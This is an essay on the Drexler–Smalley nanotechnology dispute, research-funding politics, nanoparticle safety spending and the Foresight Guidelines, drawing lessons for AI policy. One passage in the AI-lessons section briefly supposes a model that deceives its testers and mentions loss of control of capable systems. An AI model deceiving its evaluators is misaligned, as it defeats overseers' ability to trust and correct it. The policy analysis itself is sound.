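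Drexler's allies disagreed about how much work remained. The Foresight Institute insisted that no scientific breakthroughs were needed and called the supposed evidence against this view "a chemists' urban legend". The Nanofactory Collaboration, which works on diamond-based designs, is easier to trust on this point. Since 2001 it has kept a list of unsolved technical challenges that includes Moriarty's and Jones's criticisms. It describes the list as long and almost certainly incomplete.

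Jones had a stake in the debate because he favoured a rival approach that would copy the working principles of cells in synthetic materials. He also doubted that success would be worth the cost. Diamond's strength matters for manufacturing objects, but he expected nanotechnology to have larger effects in computing, energy and medicine, where other methods might succeed sooner. A funding agency that agreed with him could have turned Drexler down without accepting the "fat fingers" objection.

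### The word and the money

In "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding" (2004), Drexler offers a rival explanation based on the funding coalition. He argues that the coalition gained "the Feynman mystique" for unrelated research by stretching the word "nanotechnology", and that it shut out the original idea to protect its grants. This overlaps with his complaint about grey goo, but here the frightening image matters only because a budget was at stake, and almost any other embarrassment might have had the same effect.

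*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a study by two Finnish management researchers, provides independent evidence for much of this. They interviewed 16 participants and read 52 Foresight newsletters, 262 items from Science, 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. A science lobbyist told them that in the 1990s biomedical research was on course to double its budget in five years while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stayed flat, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. A physicist recalled researchers "hyping way beyond Drexler" to win the initiative. After they won it, those promises became awkward, and in November 2000 a Stanford biophysicist told Science that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

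Smalley's path fits this story well. In the 2003 letters, he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 got him started in nanotechnology. Granqvist and Laurila list him as a keynote speaker at the Foresight Institute's conferences in 1995 and 1997. Federal agencies formed a working group to plan a national programme in September 1998, and the following June he told Congress that Drexler's version was a dream. He may simply have thought harder about the chemistry in between. The Foresight Institute notes, though, that in the later debate he kept his conclusion but replaced his argument about manipulator fingers with one about water.

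The charge that scientists stole the word is weaker. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, traces "nanotechnology" to the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Granqvist and Laurila found that a British laboratory was offering funds in October 1987 for work at 0.1 to 100 nanometres, barely a year after Drexler's book and long before Clinton's initiative. Jones describes many separate fields, among them microchip fabrication, surface physics and the chemistry of fine powders, each with its own heroes and history, rather than a single scientific establishment that took over a visionary's idea. These fields adopted the label when politicians attached money to it, but kept their old identities.

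Drexler accused the coalition of exploiting the prestige of Feynman's 1959 talk, but he had used the talk himself and helped create that prestige. He came across it in 1979, when few remembered it, and presented it in his 1981 article as the beginning of the field. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey 2008) quotes his later claim that Feynman's vision "launched the global nanotechnology race" as one reason people treat the talk as the founding text. Jones, drawing on Toumey's research, says the talk had little effect when Feynman gave it.

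### A fight with two sides

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) put some of the responsibility on magazines. They call publications that are close to the scientific journals but also want a wider readership "para-scientific media", and their main example is Chemical and Engineering News. In their view, Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to draw the boundaries of the field in their own favour. Journalists, in turn, reduced many uncertainties about what might be possible, and when, to two opposed positions because a quarrel attracts readers, and the result influenced policy and research agendas.

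The exchange supports much of this. The magazine introduced it by asking whether assemblers were "physically possible" and announced that two of the field's biggest advocates would "square off". Jones's answer, that assemblers were probably possible and probably impractical, did not fit a yes-or-no question. His own work was later simplified in a similar way. According to Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, the contents page of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, advertised an article of his with the line that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". The article's subtitle said that biological nanobots could repair and improve the human body.

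Some of the trade press had sided with Smalley. In Nanobot's *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a journalist who covered the industry admitted that his print publication had raised Smalley "to the rank of the gods".

Kaplan and Radin explain the form of the debate better than its outcome. The federal programme had excluded molecular manufacturing from the start, almost four years before the letters appeared. The letters came out two days before President Bush signed the new nanotechnology Act, too late to affect its text. The format also had a precedent. In 1989 the writer Simson Garfinkel published a critique under the line "Chemistry says it can't happen". Garfinkel (1990) republished it in the Whole Earth Review, a counterculture magazine, followed by Drexler's rebuttal, Garfinkel's response and a final reply from Drexler.

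### Which account fits better

Garfinkel's article is evidence that competition for funds doesn't explain everything, because chemists were already rejecting Drexler's ideas a decade before there was a federal programme to protect. Private money was also available. Drexler's admirers included successful computer entrepreneurs, as Jones notes, and in 1996 the Foresight Institute announced a $250,000 prize for major advances. Zyvex, a company with links to the institute, started up the following year. If there had been a quick way to build an assembler, a lack of government grants need not have stopped Drexler's supporters. But they could hardly have paid for the decades of basic research that Jones thought it would need.

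The chemistry account also has a weakness, because few of the people who dismissed Drexler had examined his work. Moriarty estimated that only a tiny share of nanoscale researchers had read any of Drexler's books. At a workshop of nanoscale scientists, he found that most knew nothing of Drexler beyond the grey goo. About thirty students had been through Moriarty's research group, and none had come because of Drexler. This undercuts the claim that Drexler inspired the field, but it also means that most of the field never rejected his designs on their merits. Jones, who did read Drexler's work, wrote in 2011 that scientists had largely left its technical details unexamined, and that fears arising from the radical vision had strongly motivated them to call it impossible in public.

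Difficulty probably explains why nobody built an assembler, regardless of who controlled the funding. But federal agencies regularly pay for difficult research, so it does not explain why they declined to fund even the exploratory experiments that the 2006 review recommended. The desire to keep an embarrassing related field out of the budget is a more convincing reason for that decision.

The two sides also blamed each other for endangering public support. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had been invited to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". He read the best thirty and found that nearly half took self-replicating nanobots to be possible and that most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler. Drexler had already warned that trying to calm the public with false claims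 of impossibility would fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash". The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003) agreed in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that the denial would backfire. Smalley's evidence was thin, since it came from thirty selected essays written a year after *Prey*, and Drexler and Kurzweil offered only a prediction.

### What each account implies for AI

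If chemistry decided the outcome, people who warn about AI should first persuade experts in neighbouring fields that the system they fear is possible. Drexler came to a similar view. Open Philanthropy (2014) records his opinion that serious efforts to promote policy research on his technology would be premature until there were credible and widely accepted assessments of its feasibility. Following this advice for AI is risky, because the dangerous system might arrive before the experts agree. But AI researchers have working systems to test, which Drexler never had. They can settle some narrower questions by experiment, such as whether a given model deceives its testers, and a sceptic who calls such behaviour impossible has to account for the results.

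If competition for funds decided the outcome, the lesson for AI is to watch how people respond when a warning threatens their funding. Researchers and companies that depend on AI funding have a reason to call a danger impossible, and a useful sign of this bias is that their conclusion stays the same while their argument for it changes. A financial motive doesn't show that a claim is false, and it can also favor warnings. Drexler told Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous American research "imperative", so his warnings were also an argument for funding his own field. People who raise money to study AI risk have a similar interest in others taking the risk seriously.

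A government that puts large sums into "AI safety" should expect researchers in established fields to claim that their existing work already counts, and some of them will be right. The original worry, that people might lose control of very capable systems, could then drop out of the definition without anyone refuting it. Funders could guard against this by naming loss of control in the terms of the grant and by commissioning the kind of independent review that Smalley ignored, before magazine coverage divides people into two camps.

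## The view that fear of a public backlash made the field more careful

Drexler and Smalley each accused the other of endangering public support for nanotechnology. In 2003 many officials and scientists also feared a public backlash, and some people who worked on the field's risks think this fear did good. They say it led governments to fund health and safety research, and scientists to listen to critics, before anyone was harmed.

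### The example of genetically modified crops

The precedent they had in mind was genetically modified (GM) food. In the early 1990s the companies developing GM crops looked unstoppable, according to Phillips (2003) in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, published in Times Higher Education. Then European campaigners took up the issue, at a time when mad cow disease had made British shoppers distrust official assurances about food. Activists sabotaged research sites and consumers boycotted products. Britain put a three-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially, and by the summer of 2003, according to Scientific American's *Nanotech*, new rules required European shops to label any food with GM ingredients.

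The industry caused some of the damage itself. American exporters shipped modified and ordinary soya beans mixed together, so Europeans could not avoid the modified kind. The seed company Monsanto talked freely with its critics at first and then stopped. Vicki Colvin, who directed a centre for biological and environmental nanotechnology at Rice, Smalley's university, told Phillips that this silence caused distrust and made the company look sinister. One critic, a small Canadian group called RAFI, coined the word "terminator" for a Monsanto technique that made seeds sterile, and the outcry led the company to drop its plans to sell the technique.

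By 2003 RAFI, which had renamed itself the ETC Group, was campaigning about nanotechnology. The Physics World editorial *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) described the "nightmare scenario" for scientists as the public rejecting nanotechnology as it had rejected GM food. Lord Sainsbury, Britain's science minister, said the government would not allow a scare to rival the one over GM crops.

Smalley thought people were overdoing the parallel. "After all, we're not advising that you eat nanotech stuff," he told Phillips. A few weeks later the ETC Group reprinted the remark under the heading "Kraft (and USDA) Might Be Surprised!", because Kraft and the US Department of Agriculture were both studying nanoparticles for use in packaging and eventually in food.

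### The call for a moratorium

The ETC Group first asked for a halt in 2002. It wanted an immediate stop to commercial production of new nanomaterials, according to Foresight Institute's sardonic notice of the appeal, *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. The group based its appeal on a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where participants heard that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of laboratory animals.

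ETC Group repeated the demand in January 2003 in an 80-page report, *The Big Down*. Its director, Pat Mooney, complained that the technology was developing "in an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". According to Semiconductor Digest, the group also wanted to shut down all research on molecular manufacturing. Drexler had proposed that work, and federal agencies would not fund it. Mooney worried less about grey goo than about "green goo", by which he meant living organisms that engineers had altered at the molecular scale. Yeast and fungi already reproduce, so nobody would have to work out how to build a replicator. Colvin saw no more evidence for green goo than for grey goo.

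ETC Group made its better argument, which was about particles, in *No Small Matter II* (April 2003). Regulators did not test a substance in nanoparticle form if they had already approved it in larger pieces. Titanium dioxide, which makes ordinary sunscreen white, shows why that might matter. As nanoparticles it turns transparent, which is why cosmetics companies wanted it, but it can also become highly reactive under ultraviolet light and produce free radicals, unstable fragments that attack organic molecules. Because its chemical formula stays the same, the change triggered no new safety test.

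The group's other example was carbon nanotubes, on which the evidence conflicted. Researchers in Warsaw put nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs and concluded after four weeks that working with them was unlikely to pose any health risk. A NASA team found that all three kinds it tested were more toxic than quartz dust, which gives miners silicosis. DuPont's laboratory found them less toxic than quartz, with harmful effects that seemed to lessen after two months. All three teams put the material directly into the animals' airways, a cruder method than letting them breathe it, and none followed the animals beyond 90 days.

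Three small studies with conflicting results justify more research, and perhaps protecting factory workers in the meantime. The ETC Group went much further and called a mandatory moratorium "the only reasonable policy response", arguing that consumers were already using the products. It also appealed to the scientists' own fear of a backlash, warning that an industry that mishandled simple particles would have no credibility when more sophisticated applications arrived. Scientific American then reported the demand as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which was broader than what the group had asked for and easier to dismiss. No government imposed either moratorium.

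### From goo to particles

In Britain, newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles, who had been prominent in the argument over GM food, was worried about nanotechnology, supposedly after reading *Prey*. Headlines portrayed him as crusading against grey goo.

Editors in the scientific press that summer advised researchers not to dismiss their critics, however silly some of the claims. The two easiest replies were likely to backfire. A flat assurance that nanotechnology was harmless would remind people of officials saying that beef was safe. Calling it familiar chemistry and physics under a new name would contradict years of announcements promising a revolution. Physics World told physicists not to expect the public to separate one kind of nanotechnology from another, since scientists of every sort had used the label in grant proposals when it suited them. The magazine also recalled a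 research reactor at Brookhaven in New York State that closed in 1997 after a radioactive leak, which posed no health risk but frightened some well-known neighbours.

Lord Sainsbury asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. The activist research group Corporate Watch (2004) accused him of wanting to "park" the controversy, since he had already declared that nanotechnology raised no special issues for society. If that was his aim, it failed. The academies' report, published on 29 July 2004, dismissed grey goo in the paragraph that cited Drexler's supposed retraction, but it asked for immediate research on free nanoparticles, which people might inhale or absorb, unlike particles fixed inside a solid object. The Royal Society's web summary, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), describes free nanoparticles as "one small area" of the field.

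The academies also wanted regulators to check whether existing rules were adequate, and wanted scientific advisers to fully assess the safety of nanoparticles before manufacturers put them in products. Corporate Watch was delighted and said the minister's "heavy guns" had backfired.

The argument had changed a good deal in eighteen months. ETC Group's *Nanotech* (2004), a press release from the same July, contrasts the open discussion of particle risks in Europe and North America with the climate a year earlier. Prince Charles's position had also changed. *When small is not always beautiful*, an editorial from the following month, reports his warning that nanotechnology without proper supervision could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, a pill for morning sickness that caused birth defects. He was now worried about an inadequately tested product, a problem toxicologists know how to investigate.

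This is the best evidence that alarm helped. A far-fetched fear, in a country still upset about GM food, led to an official inquiry, which shifted attention from the fear to a question that laboratories could answer. Scientists had already noticed the gap in research, but the alarm gave politicians a reason to ask about it. The agency meeting about animal livers took place in 2002, the same year that Colvin's team was "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials.

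Action lagged behind discussion. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis reports that in late 2006 the academies said they were "seriously concerned at the lack of progress". By then, the only American regulation aimed at nanomaterials was an ordinance in Berkeley, California, that required companies to disclose their work with them in the city.

### What the American programme spent on safety

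The National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget is a rougher but more durable measure of the field's care. The ETC Group calculated in April 2003 that 2.9 per cent of the initiative's $710 million went to environmental implications, including projects that only applied nanotechnology to environmental problems. Colvin told Phillips that toxicology should eventually get about 10 per cent. Smalley saw no need for special vigilance, and Mihail Roco, who ran the initiative, thought it was too early to discuss speculative risks.

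The Congressional Research Service (2014), which does research for members of Congress, published the initiative's spending on environmental, health and safety research from 2007, when it became a separate budget category. The 2006 figure comes from GAO's *Accuracy of Data on Federally Funded Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2008), testimony by the government's auditors. Figures for recent years come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), where the nearest category, "responsible development", does not exactly match the earlier one. Each percentage is the safety figure divided by that year's total.

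| Fiscal year | Safety research ($ million) | Whole initiative ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351.2 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554.4 | 4.4% |
| 2009 (without stimulus money) | 74.5 | 1,701.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2014 (estimate) | 113.3 | 1,537.5 | 7.4% |
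| 2015 (request) | 112.4 | 1,536.9 | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

Safety research's share of nanotechnology spending was about the same in 2006 as the ETC Group had found in 2003, so it did not grow during the years when alarm was greatest. Safety spending then tripled between 2006 and 2013, but its share jumped in 2013 more because other spending fell than because safety spending rose. Total spending fell by $307 million that year, mainly because the Defense Department reported $256 million less, while safety research gained only $5 million.

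The initiative's official figures also included projects that were not mainly about safety. The auditors found that 22 of the 119 projects agencies had counted as safety research in 2006, worth about $7 million, mainly had other aims, such as using nanotechnology to clean up pollution. They also found relevant work that agencies had not counted, but could not tell how much there was.

Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006) describes the physicist Andrew Maynard opening a jar of calcium powder in a crowded conference room, releasing a puff of nanoparticles, and asking whether it was safe to breathe. He said that neither he nor anyone else knew. Maynard had co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, and was by then chief science adviser to a project on emerging nanotechnologies at the Wilson Center, a Washington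 policy institute. He wanted $100 million for risk research over two years.

Maynard (2008) estimated in testimony to a House committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, that only $13 million, about 1 per cent of the initiative's 2006 budget, had paid for research highly relevant to risk. European countries had spent about $24 million. He asked Congress to reserve at least 10 per cent of the budget for safety, including $50 million a year for specific questions that regulators and industry needed answered. The share has never reached 10 per cent.

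The timing of the increase fits his campaign, the auditors and a series of congressional hearings better than it fits Prince Charles or the ETC Group. In September 2006 the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that the government was on the right path but "sauntering down it". Perhaps these people would have had no audience without the earlier publicity, but the budget doesn't show whether that is true.

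The later figures suggest that such care may not last. By 2024 spending was less than half its 2013 level. The request for 2026 would cut the whole initiative by about a third and responsible development by about two thirds. It would give nothing to the institute that studies workplace safety, which received $10.5 million in 2024. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if fear of a backlash had motivated the research and then faded, although toxicologists may also have answered some of the urgent questions in the meantime, and the change of category makes the comparison less reliable.

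### Maynard and Dudley's argument

Maynard looked back more warmly in 2023, in a commentary for Nature Nanotechnology written with Sean Dudley. Both were then at Arizona State University, and they summarised the piece for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They argue that people in nanotechnology had good reason to fear a repeat of the GM affair. The field responded by bringing in many people, including scholars, activists, educators and policymakers, who knew little about nanotechnology but saw problems that specialists had missed. Government agencies, companies and international bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked with them on standards and joint projects. Congress wrote the commitment to participation into the 2003 Act, and federal money then paid for university centres that practised it. Maynard and Dudley think this laid the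 foundation for nanotechnology to thrive, and that the chips behind modern AI now depend on it.

They complained that the AI field was not doing the same. The White House was mostly consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They wrote that people outside the field may not understand a technology's details but can often understand its implications perfectly well.

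Maynard is an unusually good witness, but he is also describing his own work, and his 2008 testimony is harder to reconcile with a success story. More than four years after the Act, he told Congress that developing nanotechnology without understanding its risks was "like driving blindfolded", and that safe products would not emerge if its promoters were "calling all the shots". The two accounts are compatible if pressure from people like him was part of the participation he now praises. GAO found that agencies were coordinating their safety research well and that officials were happy with the arrangement. It also noted that neither the initiative nor Maynard's old working group could make an agency fund anything, so critics got a hearing but the agencies kept control of the budget.

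### Why the backlash never came

In the blog post *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, Brigitte Nerlich (2018), a University of Nottingham professor who followed these debates, observes that nanotechnology never provoked the outcry academics had expected, "despite of (or because of)" the efforts to engage the public. There were some protests, and extremists bombed researchers, as Maynard and Dudley recall, but shoppers did not revolt as they had over GM food.

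The absence of a backlash does not show whether the fear was justified. The precautions may have prevented one, but if the fear was misplaced, there would have been no backlash anyway and the precautions would get the credit.

One way to separate the two is to ask how engagement could have prevented a backlash. It might have satisfied the few campaigners and journalists who could have started a scare, or it might have kept companies from a blunder like the mixed soya beans. It can't have done much by winning over the general public, because public awareness stayed low throughout, as Nerlich notes and surveys from the period show.

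The known examples of company behaviour are not very encouraging. The New Atlantis describes a Samsung washing machine that released silver ions, which the company said killed bacteria. Because of that claim, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate the machine as a pesticide. Samsung could have avoided this regulation by changing only its advertisements, and other companies reportedly did remove similar claims from their marketing. Consumers who never hear that a product contains nanoparticles are unlikely to boycott it, but keeping them unaware is concealment, and the lack of labels on GM products is what made Europeans so angry.

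Synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms, also suggests that the fear was misplaced. According to Nerlich, it had no equivalent of Drexler or Crichton, and there was practically no public debate about it in 2018. Scientists in that field also made efforts to be open, so the case is not a clean control. Still, most new laboratory technologies probably do not provoke a public backlash, and GM food did so under special conditions. People ate it, many of them had just lived through mad cow disease, and Monsanto made a convenient villain. Nanotechnology, by contrast, was spread across sunscreens, tennis rackets and car parts from more than a hundred producers. Most likely, alarm changed what scientists studied, at least for a decade, and had much less to do with how the public reacted.

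### Whose interests engagement served

Some critics think the purpose of listening to the public was to protect research funding. Some of the evidence comes from the scientists' side. A 2003 editorial in Physics World supported bringing in experts on ethics "if only to show" that nanotechnology raised the same questions as any other new technology. It added that opposition "should start to fade" if scientists could also demonstrate that nanotechnology posed no danger. The magazine's model was the Human Genome Project, which had spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical and social questions and was received far better than GM food. That spending may not explain the better reception, since people more readily accept a project that promises cures than one that alters their food.

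In 2007, The New Atlantis identified a second set of interests, among the academics. It mocked social scientists who were "palpably excited" to try out citizen juries and consensus conferences at government expense, and whose favourite theme was the importance of social science. It expected them to talk mainly to each other. It took research on particle safety more seriously but thought that work was badly disorganised.

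A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) also wished the group had spent less time on the "ology" and more on working out which risks were real, and thought that "we probably lost ten years because of this". Arguing about nanotechnology as a whole had delayed the work of finding out which particles were harmful, and to whom.

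Engagement can still be worthwhile, because the sponsors of an inquiry do not always get the answer they want. Lord Sainsbury apparently wanted reassurance and received a list of demands. The academies could make those demands because they were independent and had a specific hazard to point to. Someone who followed Maynard and Dudley's advice on AI could consult a great many people and still have neither independent participants nor a specific hazard. It would be worth asking beforehand whether the participants can publish findings that the sponsor dislikes, and whether anyone has set aside money to act on them.

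## The arguments for and against rules a field writes for itself

Maynard and Dudley wanted outsiders to help steer a new technology from the start. Earlier, in 1999, a dozen people who expected molecular manufacturing had met to write their own safety rules, the Foresight Guidelines, for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

### The Monterey workshop

The Foresight Institute and a related research foundation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, sponsored the meeting in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute listed twelve participants, including Drexler, Christine Peterson, Ralph Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, the foundation's chairman, who did most of the later rewriting. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, also took part. Reynolds (2003) wrote in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that the group came from the scientific,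 defence, environmental and legal communities. Neither Smalley nor any other well-known critic of the proposal was on the list.

The participants passed drafts around for more than a year. They were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out in April 2000. They invited Joy to a discussion in May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute published the text on 14 June with a milder version of this idea, an insurance discount for developers who certify that they comply.

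### The design rules

The drafters mostly used words like "should" and "discouraged". They were firmest about replicators, which "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment", and they listed several ways to prevent this.

In 1986 Drexler proposed a safeguard that would make a self-copying device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that only its operators could supply. Phoenix and Drexler's later factory design kept the instructions on an outside computer, so that switching off the transmission would stop the copying.

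Some devices might still need to carry their own blueprint, and the drafters worried that these could evolve. A bacterium with an error in its copied DNA usually still works and occasionally works better, so natural selection can act on it. The drafters wanted the blueprint encrypted so that any copying error would scramble all of it once decoded. The faulty copy could then build nothing, and no mutant would survive to multiply. A separate rule called for encrypted instructions to discourage piracy and the irresponsible spread of designs. According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson was most interested in this use of encryption, as a guard against hijacking, and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses.

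The list also included expiry dates, a record of every copy made, and control signals routed through the whole device so that a broken-off part could not work alone.

A second group of rules covered access. Access to the products of molecular manufacturing should be unrestricted unless it threatened global security. Only "responsible actors" who had agreed to the Guidelines should get the technology for making them, and those who refused should, if possible, be put at a commercial disadvantage. The drafters did not say who would put these rules into effect. They endorsed no treaty, but they hoped future versions of the Guidelines would be specific enough to support enforceable law, with certified laboratories, surprise inspections and stiff penalties.

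### The score sheets and the 2006 draft

In 2004 Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines as three score sheets, one each for professionals, companies and governments, in a format he had seen in corporate quality-control programmes. Users were to score themselves from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance) on each item. The sheets for professionals and companies have eight items each, for a maximum of 40 points, and the sheet for governments has eleven, for a maximum of 55. Jacobstein set no pass mark and did not ask anyone to send in their results.

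Another problem with the sheet for companies, as the Foresight Institute published it, is that seven of its eight items concern molecular manufacturing or self-replicating machines. A firm selling sunscreen particles in 2004 had neither, so it could arguably have claimed 35 of the 40 points without doing anything. Only the remaining item, on controls suited to the actual risks, such as protection for workers who might inhale carbon nanotubes, would have measured the firm's own safety practices.

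The main advice had also changed. Phoenix and Drexler had just published their design for a factory without replicators, and Jacobstein now wanted developers to avoid replicators except "in approved and controlled circumstances". Regulators were supposed to give that approval, but none had taken on the role.

In a draft of the sixth version of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) narrowed the prohibition again, to "autonomous" replicators that carry both the machinery and the instructions for copying themselves. Replicators that relied on outside supplies or signals might be acceptable in medicine or environmental monitoring. He also wrote more about people who would ignore the rules. He thought a sophisticated terrorist group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator able to spread in nature, and he conceded that a determined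 adversary could get around most guidelines. In response, he proposed a system of monitoring and countermeasures similar to the active shields Drexler described in 1986.

In 2004 the Guidelines said that "soft law", meaning professional norms that no court enforces, might be as effective as binding law "in some instances". In 2006 Jacobstein wrote that such norms are "at least as effective", but cited nothing to support the stronger claim.

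### The case for writing the rules early

Reynolds, who had taken part in the work, gave the fullest defence of the approach. He expected that Congress would one day learn of nanotechnology through a burst of alarming publicity and legislate in a hurry. His example was a 1995 Time cover story about internet pornography, which relied on a study that was later discredited. The story is generally thought to have prompted the Communications Decency Act. He argued that rules written calmly in advance would act as an "inoculation" by giving panicked legislators something sensible to borrow. Nobody was yet making money from molecular manufacturing, so no company had a reason to weaken the rules.

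He also thought professional norms could reach further than inspectors. If researchers regard a rule as morally binding, each of them helps enforce it and can notice misconduct that an official would miss, and newcomers pick up the attitude from colleagues. Researchers also know the subject, and an official without that background would be unlikely to think of a safeguard such as an encrypted blueprint.

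Much of the case for self-governance, though, rests on the weakness of the alternatives. Reynolds compared three policies: a ban, a military monopoly, and modest regulation of open civilian research. He saw four problems with a ban. First, it would be hard to define, since a ban on assemblers alone would leave the preparatory research legal and drive only the final steps underground, while a broad one would catch microchips and much of biotechnology. Second, research would be easy to hide, because researchers often built their own probe microscopes and needed nothing like a uranium plant. Third, officials would have to approve huge amounts of innocent work. Finally, a ban would have to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999 per cent of the research, rogue states would do the rest, and law-abiding countries would have no defence. The Guidelines make the same argument with a figure of 99.99 per cent.

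He thought a military monopoly would be little better. He cited the American rules on atomic secrets, under which some information is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. One small company applied for a patent and learned that it would lose access to its own invention unless its staff obtained security clearance.

The argument that a lawless 0.01 per cent would defy a ban also counts against a voluntary code, which the same people would ignore. Reynolds and the other drafters could reply that a code, unlike a ban, lets the responsible majority keep working and prepare defences. That is a fair reply, but it makes the world's safety depend on the majority preparing those defences first, and the code does little to help them do so.

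The argument's other weakness is that it assumes the technology is easy. Jones and other critics thought that even a well-funded public programme would need decades of basic research to get near an assembler, if it could at all. If they were right, five people with a homemade microscope would not have built one in secret, and an imperfect ban would have been much safer, and much less necessary, than Reynolds supposed.

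### The recombinant DNA precedent

The drafters knew people would doubt whether scientists could govern themselves, and they pointed to a case where scientists apparently had. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned experiments with a tumour virus and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared the experiments could produce an infectious cancer, and Berg agreed to wait.

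In 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter in Science and Nature calling for a moratorium on experiments that might create deadly bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally observed it. The following year they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out guidelines under which the research could resume. The guidelines combined secure laboratories with "biological containment", the use of organisms too weak to survive outside, which was a forerunner of the vitamin rule for replicators. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the guidelines into rules for the work it paid for.

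Reynolds called the result the last century's most successful example of technology control. The epidemics never came, and the industry flourished. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience showed that the fears had been exaggerated, and companies kept submitting their experiments for review even when they didn't have to.

The comparison with Asilomar is too favorable to the Foresight Guidelines in at least two ways. Biologists in 1975 already had the technique, and they had stopped work that they badly wanted to resume. They therefore had a strong reason to agree on rules quickly and keep to them, and the experiments that followed showed which rules were too strict. Lewis (2009), a scientist who helped to run the Foresight Institute's website, pointed out that none of this applied to replicators, which were decades away and which most scientists doubted were possible. Nobody's research for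 the next decade depended on guidance about how to stop them escaping. The safety policies that AI companies write for themselves are closer to Asilomar in this respect, since they cover systems that the companies have built or are about to build.

The other difference is that federal money backed the recombinant DNA rules. Reynolds emphasised the "soft law" in that story, but a university laboratory that broke the NIH rules risked losing its federal grants. Companies volunteered to follow rules that already bound the academic scientists in their field. Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex and a supporter of the Foresight Guidelines, wanted to tie them to funding too. In the launch press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he urged funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge of adherence from anyone they paid to do advanced nanotechnology.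 But the federal programme excluded Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing from its budget, which left no grants to attach the pledge to and so removed the most practical means of making its developers follow the Guidelines.

Asilomar also had drawbacks, which its admirers tend to mention only briefly. Lin-Easton (2001) writes in *It's Time for the Environmentalists to Think Small--Real Small* that the organisers tried to settle a question of public health while keeping the public out, and that the resulting mistrust worsened the quarrel. Reynolds himself acknowledged that successful self-regulation had left Americans with little public discussion of genetic engineering, which later helped opponents of GM food.

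### The case against the Guidelines

Lin-Easton, who had just finished law school in Hawaii, wrote the most thorough outside criticism. He judged the Guidelines by the precautionary principle of environmental law, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. His version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead and requires them to consider doing nothing. It also requires early action to prevent harm, and decisions open to everyone affected.

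He thought the technical safeguards might well be sound, but that the drafters had "given no teeth" to them. The drafters relied on an honour system, avoided recommending any real means of enforcement, and instead warned of what rogue nations would do to countries that regulated too much. He also expected environmentalists to distrust the emphasis on managing risks, because it assumes that experts can measure them. He still called the Guidelines a step in the right direction and praised the institute for inviting comment. He mainly asked for more people from outside the field, above all environmental lawyers.

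Supporters can correctly say that there was nothing to enforce in 2001. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk from January 2000, Jacobstein told his audience that the technology "has not quite happened yet". But this defence also removes much of the evidence in the Guidelines' favour. Nobody has ever released a replicator in breach of them, but there would have been no such release without them either, so this perfect record does not show whether a company with a deadline would have followed them.

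The drafters also advocated for the technology. In their introduction, they promised cheap materials fifty times stronger for their weight than titanium, and abundance for the four fifths of humanity who lack it. They wrote that controls should not prevent responsible development and that the law should do the minimum necessary. They openly hoped that self-imposed controls would make outside ones less likely. Zyvex, the first company to endorse the text, was trying to develop an assembler and employed Merkle and Freitas, two of the scientists who had worked on the text.

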